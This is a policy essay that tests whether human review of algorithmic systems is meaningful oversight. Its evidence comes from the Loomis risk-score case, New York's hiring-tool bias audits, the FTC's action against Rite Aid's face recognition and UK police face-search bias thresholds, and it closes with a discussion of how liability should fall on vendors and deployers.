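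Green found little evidence that people can reliably oversee algorithms. They defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it, and explanations can make them trust wrong answers more. London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly overruled risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release.

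A reviewer reduces errors only by correcting more wrong answers than the number of right ones they overturn. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 of those and overturns 20 correct ones leaves 90 errors. One who corrects 30 but overturns 50 correct ones leaves 120. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model overall can still help if they are right more than half the time when they overrule it.

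Some reviewers do catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Green also cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

The evidence also covers only one kind of oversight. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. That definition excludes testing a product before buying it, rerunning test records every week and switching the service off, and Green's own proposals rely on evaluation before adoption. The findings are a much greater concern for a hospital whose only safeguard is a doctor with ninety seconds for each letter than for one that also tests the service on its own records.

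### Whether a check makes a bad tool acceptable

Green's main example of the second premise is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, software that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime. The court was worried about errors, bias and the defendant's rights, but let judges use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the scores are only useful if they can change decisions, in which case all the original worries still apply.

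But the case shows only how a court justified a tool. The court might have allowed it even if nobody had offered human review as a safeguard. An organisation that expects software to save money may be willing to use it with no check, and then a weak check is an improvement. Supporting the premise would take evidence that the human review requirement caused the adoption, which is much harder to find than examples of officials mentioning human review when they defend a tool.

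Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would lend respectability to tools that nobody should use, such as those that expand surveillance. That may be true, but it is an objection to the tools themselves, however good the oversight is.

### The nearest human

The third premise comes largely from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system's reputation.

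One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. They had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to fix when the accident began. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

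Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false match from a face recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

The doctor who signs the discharge letters is in the same position. If a letter gives the wrong dose, the doctor's name is on it, even though the hospital's managers decided how many letters one doctor should sign and the vendor built the software that made the error.

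A court can hold several parties responsible for the same harm, so blaming one need not reduce the blame on another. Laws about deployers also usually place duties on the organisation. If a regulator enforces those duties against the hospital or the police department, responsibility moves up from the operator to the managers, as Elish and Green want.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, these employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. Penalties start at $500. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

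The audits report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

Many employers have too few applicants to calculate this well, so the city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, but only if it has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough real data, an auditor can use test data and explain why. Cen and Alur add that an audit can leave out some historical data, such as certain periods, as long as it discloses this.

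Shared audit data, like the hospitals' pooled letters, can hide a problem at a single employer. Suppose ten employers share an audit, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each. At nine of them the tool selects 20% of both groups, but at the tenth it selects 20% of the men and 8% of the women. The pooled rates are 20% for men and 18.8% for women, so the published ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.94, which looks acceptable even though the ratio at the tenth employer is 0.4.

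Most employers seem to have published nothing under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that has a recruiter weigh the score alongside the CV may conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider can't tell whether the recruiter actually considers both.

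This fairly directly supports Green's second premise, because employers can avoid the audit requirement for a tool by claiming that a human is involved. It also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's consumer protection department had found one. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had trouble spotting breaches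 when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that software screened them are also unlikely to complain.

Judged by the three conditions of meaningful oversight, an audit under Local Law 144 can detect one type of failure, a difference in selection rates, but it doesn't test whether the tool picks good candidates. The employer has the power to act because it can stop using the tool, but the law doesn't require it to do so after a bad result. The law relies on publicity, and most of the employers that the students checked had published nothing.

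### Rite Aid's bought face recognition

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used face recognition from two vendors in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that the software had produced thousands of false matches. Employees who acted on these matches followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

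The FTC's complaint lists the checks that it says were missing. Rite Aid:

- did not consider the risks of misidentifying people, including the higher risks to some groups;
- did not test the software before using it, or ask either vendor whether anyone had tested its accuracy;
- did not keep poor images out of the database, some of which came from employees' phones and news stories;
- did not track false matches or what employees did about them;
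- did not train employees adequately or tell them that the software could be wrong.

Rite Aid settled, so no trial tested these allegations. If they are true, the failure had almost nothing to do with Rite Aid's lack of access to the model's internals. Rite Aid didn't need a model's weights to ask a vendor for test results or to count false alarms. Some errors were obvious from the output alone. The system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the United States, and matched customers with people who were added to the database because of incidents thousands of miles away.

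Rite Aid later switched to a system that let employees report bad matches and required them to do so but, according to the FTC, did nothing to make sure they did. A 2010 FTC order had already required the company to check how its service providers protected personal data. The FTC says Rite Aid did many of these checks orally and had no supporting documents.

Of the three conditions, Rite Aid easily met the power to act, since it was a large company that could switch the system off. It failed on detection because it didn't collect the information. Whether it would have acted on good information is unknown, but it used the system for eight years without properly counting false matches, which suggests that it was not looking for a reason to stop.

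The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it later uses any automated biometric system to track customers or flag them as security risks, it must have safeguards, tell people when it enrols them or acts against them, answer complaints in writing, and stop if it can't control the risks. The chief executive must certify each year that the company is complying.

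Elish's crumple zone doesn't describe this outcome well. The employees who confronted innocent customers were the nearest humans, but the FTC charged the company and put the chief executive's name on the paperwork. The case fits the third premise better in another respect, because the FTC filed its complaint against the user, not the two vendors.

### UK police and the match threshold

UK police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face that resembles one from a security camera or a phone. The Home Office, the interior ministry, puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month in its *Summary* (2025). It buys an algorithm made by the company Cognitec and runs the system. The minister Jones (2025), in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, called the Home Office the provider and the forces the users. A force is therefore in much the same position as the hospital,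 with a supplier that depends on another company's model.

The software scores how alike two faces are and returns those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested its accuracy for different groups. At the setting that police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. It also returned innocent people when the person sought wasn't in the database. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, gives the rate of these false positives as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The Morning Star reports a rate of 9.9% for Black women at the lower setting.

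The Home Office published this in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month.

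At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Some of the 10,500 lost matches would have led to the right person and some to the wrong one, so the forces' complaint deserves consideration. They could have rerun a month of old searches at both thresholds and counted how many of the lost matches had turned out to be correct, but the reversal came within a month, which left little time for this.

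The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias much later. In *Biometrics*, another written answer, Hanson (2025) said that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) said that this had happened only the week before, and that the ICO was disappointed not to have heard earlier.

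When the findings came out, the Home Office pointed to its manual safeguards. A trained user and an investigating officer both have to look at every match, and police have to find other evidence before they act. Green distrusts this kind of assurance, and there is reason to doubt it here, because the software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million and its mistakes will tend to look convincing to a person too.

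A police inspectorate report in November 2026 examined how well the safeguards worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries. Some acted on matches without enough other evidence, and in a few cases this led to "inappropriate investigative action". CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, adds in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that police did not always log their use of the tool.

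Nobody has published a count of the people harmed. Wilding and Boffey found that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. When a member of Parliament asked for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones (2026), in *Police*, gave none and said that the inspectorate would look into whether the bias had affected people. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is only mildly reassuring if officers don't always record the searches.

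Unlike Rite Aid, the police met the first two conditions. They had an excellent test from an independent laboratory, and the council could change the threshold and did. They failed the third when acting on the result became inconvenient. The council doesn't seem to have restored the higher threshold. CaraComp reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, which is much closer to the old 56% than to 14%.

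Police sometimes give up a convenient tool because it may be flawed. Before the ICO's audit, Essex Police paused its live face recognition cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Harm per use and amount of use

The dispute over whether weak oversight is worse than none comes down to a short calculation. Suppose oversight cuts the average harm of each use by a share c, but makes people comfortable enough to increase use by a share g. Then:

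total harm with oversight ÷ total harm without it = (1 − c) × (1 + g)

If harm per use falls by 20% (c) and use grows by 50% (g), total harm is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 times its original level, a rise of 20%. Growth in use exactly cancels the benefit when it equals c ÷ (1 − c).

| Cut in harm per use | Extra use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

Critics who believe that reviewers catch little therefore need to show only that a check increases use slightly, since even a small increase would cancel its benefit. If a check removes 80% of the harm, they would have to show that it made use grow fivefold.

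Neither number is known for any of the three cases. Experiments on reviewers suggest that c varies widely with the task. In one experiment, questioning an AI model helped people with about a fifth of its wrong answers, while human review removed almost nine tenths of the serious errors in speech-recognition notes.

The evidence on g, the rise in use caused by reassurance about human checks, is worse. British police ran more than 250,000 face searches in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). They ran 291,341 in the year to March 2026, a rise of up to 17%. If reassurance had caused all of that rise, the checks would have had to cut harm per search by about 14% to keep total harm from increasing. A more obvious cause is that the inspectorate had told forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the databases before closing an investigation.

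Other evidence suggests that g can be small or even negative. Rite Aid expanded its system to hundreds of stores without any test to reassure the company. American hospitals that checked their predictive models most thoroughly were less likely to be using generative AI already than hospitals that did only some checks. Critics would expect the opposite, though the more thorough hospitals may be more cautious in general.

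Total harm also leaves out the benefits of extra use. Suppose 1,000 uses each bring 10 euros of benefit and 4 euros of harm, for a net gain of 6,000 euros. If harm per use falls by 20% (c) and use grows by 50% (g), total harm rises from 4,000 to 4,800 euros, but benefits rise from 10,000 to 15,000, so the net gain is 10,200. Even if the extra 500 uses were less valuable than the first 1,000, they would be worth having as long as each brought more benefit than the 3.20 euros of harm it caused.

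This is a serious reply to the critics when the same people get the benefits and the harm, as with patients whose letters arrive sooner but are occasionally wrong. It is weaker for face recognition, because a shop gains when it stops a thief, but an innocent customer searched by staff in front of her family gains very little. The calculation combines the shop's gain and the customer's harm as if both fell on the same person.

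### What duties on deployers have produced

Defenders of these duties argue that the resulting records, complaints and demands on vendors improve the systems over time, even if each check is weak. The best evidence for this comes from the British police, where a duty on the user led to a better model. Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their actions affect different groups. Jones said that the Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test so that forces could satisfy themselves that they were meeting this duty. The test found the bias, and the Home Office then bought a new algorithm, which it says can run with no statistically significant bias.

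The Home Office had the first findings in March 2024, but the new algorithm was not due for operational testing until early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* shows that Cognitec had reduced its error rates in later versions while the police were still using an old one. A buyer might have learned this without a laboratory by asking its vendor about newer versions.

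The publicity also had political effects. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a law on these technologies and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. The government began its consultation on the day the test results came out, so the test was probably not the only cause.

In New York, the comptroller could count possible breaches only because the law had imposed a duty. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Outsiders could also examine the audits published under the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected these audits for their auditing company and identified problems with the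 data and measures that other cities could avoid. This evidence does not show that any applicant was treated more fairly as a result.

The Rite Aid order may have the widest reach, because the FTC treated the failure to ask a vendor about accuracy as part of the company's misconduct. Any American retailer now has a legal reason to ask, and if every customer asks, it makes commercial sense for a vendor to prepare an answer. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023) reports that FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wanted companies to treat the order as a "baseline". A count of contracts that have since included accuracy figures would be better evidence of the order's reach.

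### Who should bear liability

A common principle in law and economics is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose the drafting service drops allergies from long records. The vendor could fix this once for 50,000 euros, while 1,000 hospitals would each have to spend 2,000 euros a year on extra checks, or 2 million euros a year together. If only the hospitals are liable, the vendor has little reason to spend the 50,000. But if a hospital uses the service for newborn babies after the vendor has warned against it, only the hospital can cheaply prevent the harm.

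The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves some liability toward vendors. It counts software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Both powers help with the access gap, since neither a patient nor a hospital could otherwise see how the model works.

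In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company that supplied the screening software, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

Green wants to put more responsibility on the leaders who decide to adopt a system. A government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as the agency proposes, and the public would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. This requirement would have been a good test of the Home Office's manual safeguards. A 60-bed hospital could not produce such evidence alone, but a vendor or a group of hospitals could run one experiment with planted errors and share the results.

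Making vendors more liable also has drawbacks for weak deployers. A vendor that expects claims will raise its prices, and may refuse customers that look too small or careless. A hospital that expects the vendor to pay may also check less carefully. These are reasons to divide liability, but not to leave all of it with the deployer.

The European directive addresses the crumple zone fairly directly. A company that supplies a defective product can't escape or reduce its liability to the injured person just because somebody else also made a mistake. If the drafting service gets a dose wrong and a tired doctor signs the letter, the patient can still claim in full from the vendor, even if the hospital's contract caps the vendor's liability.
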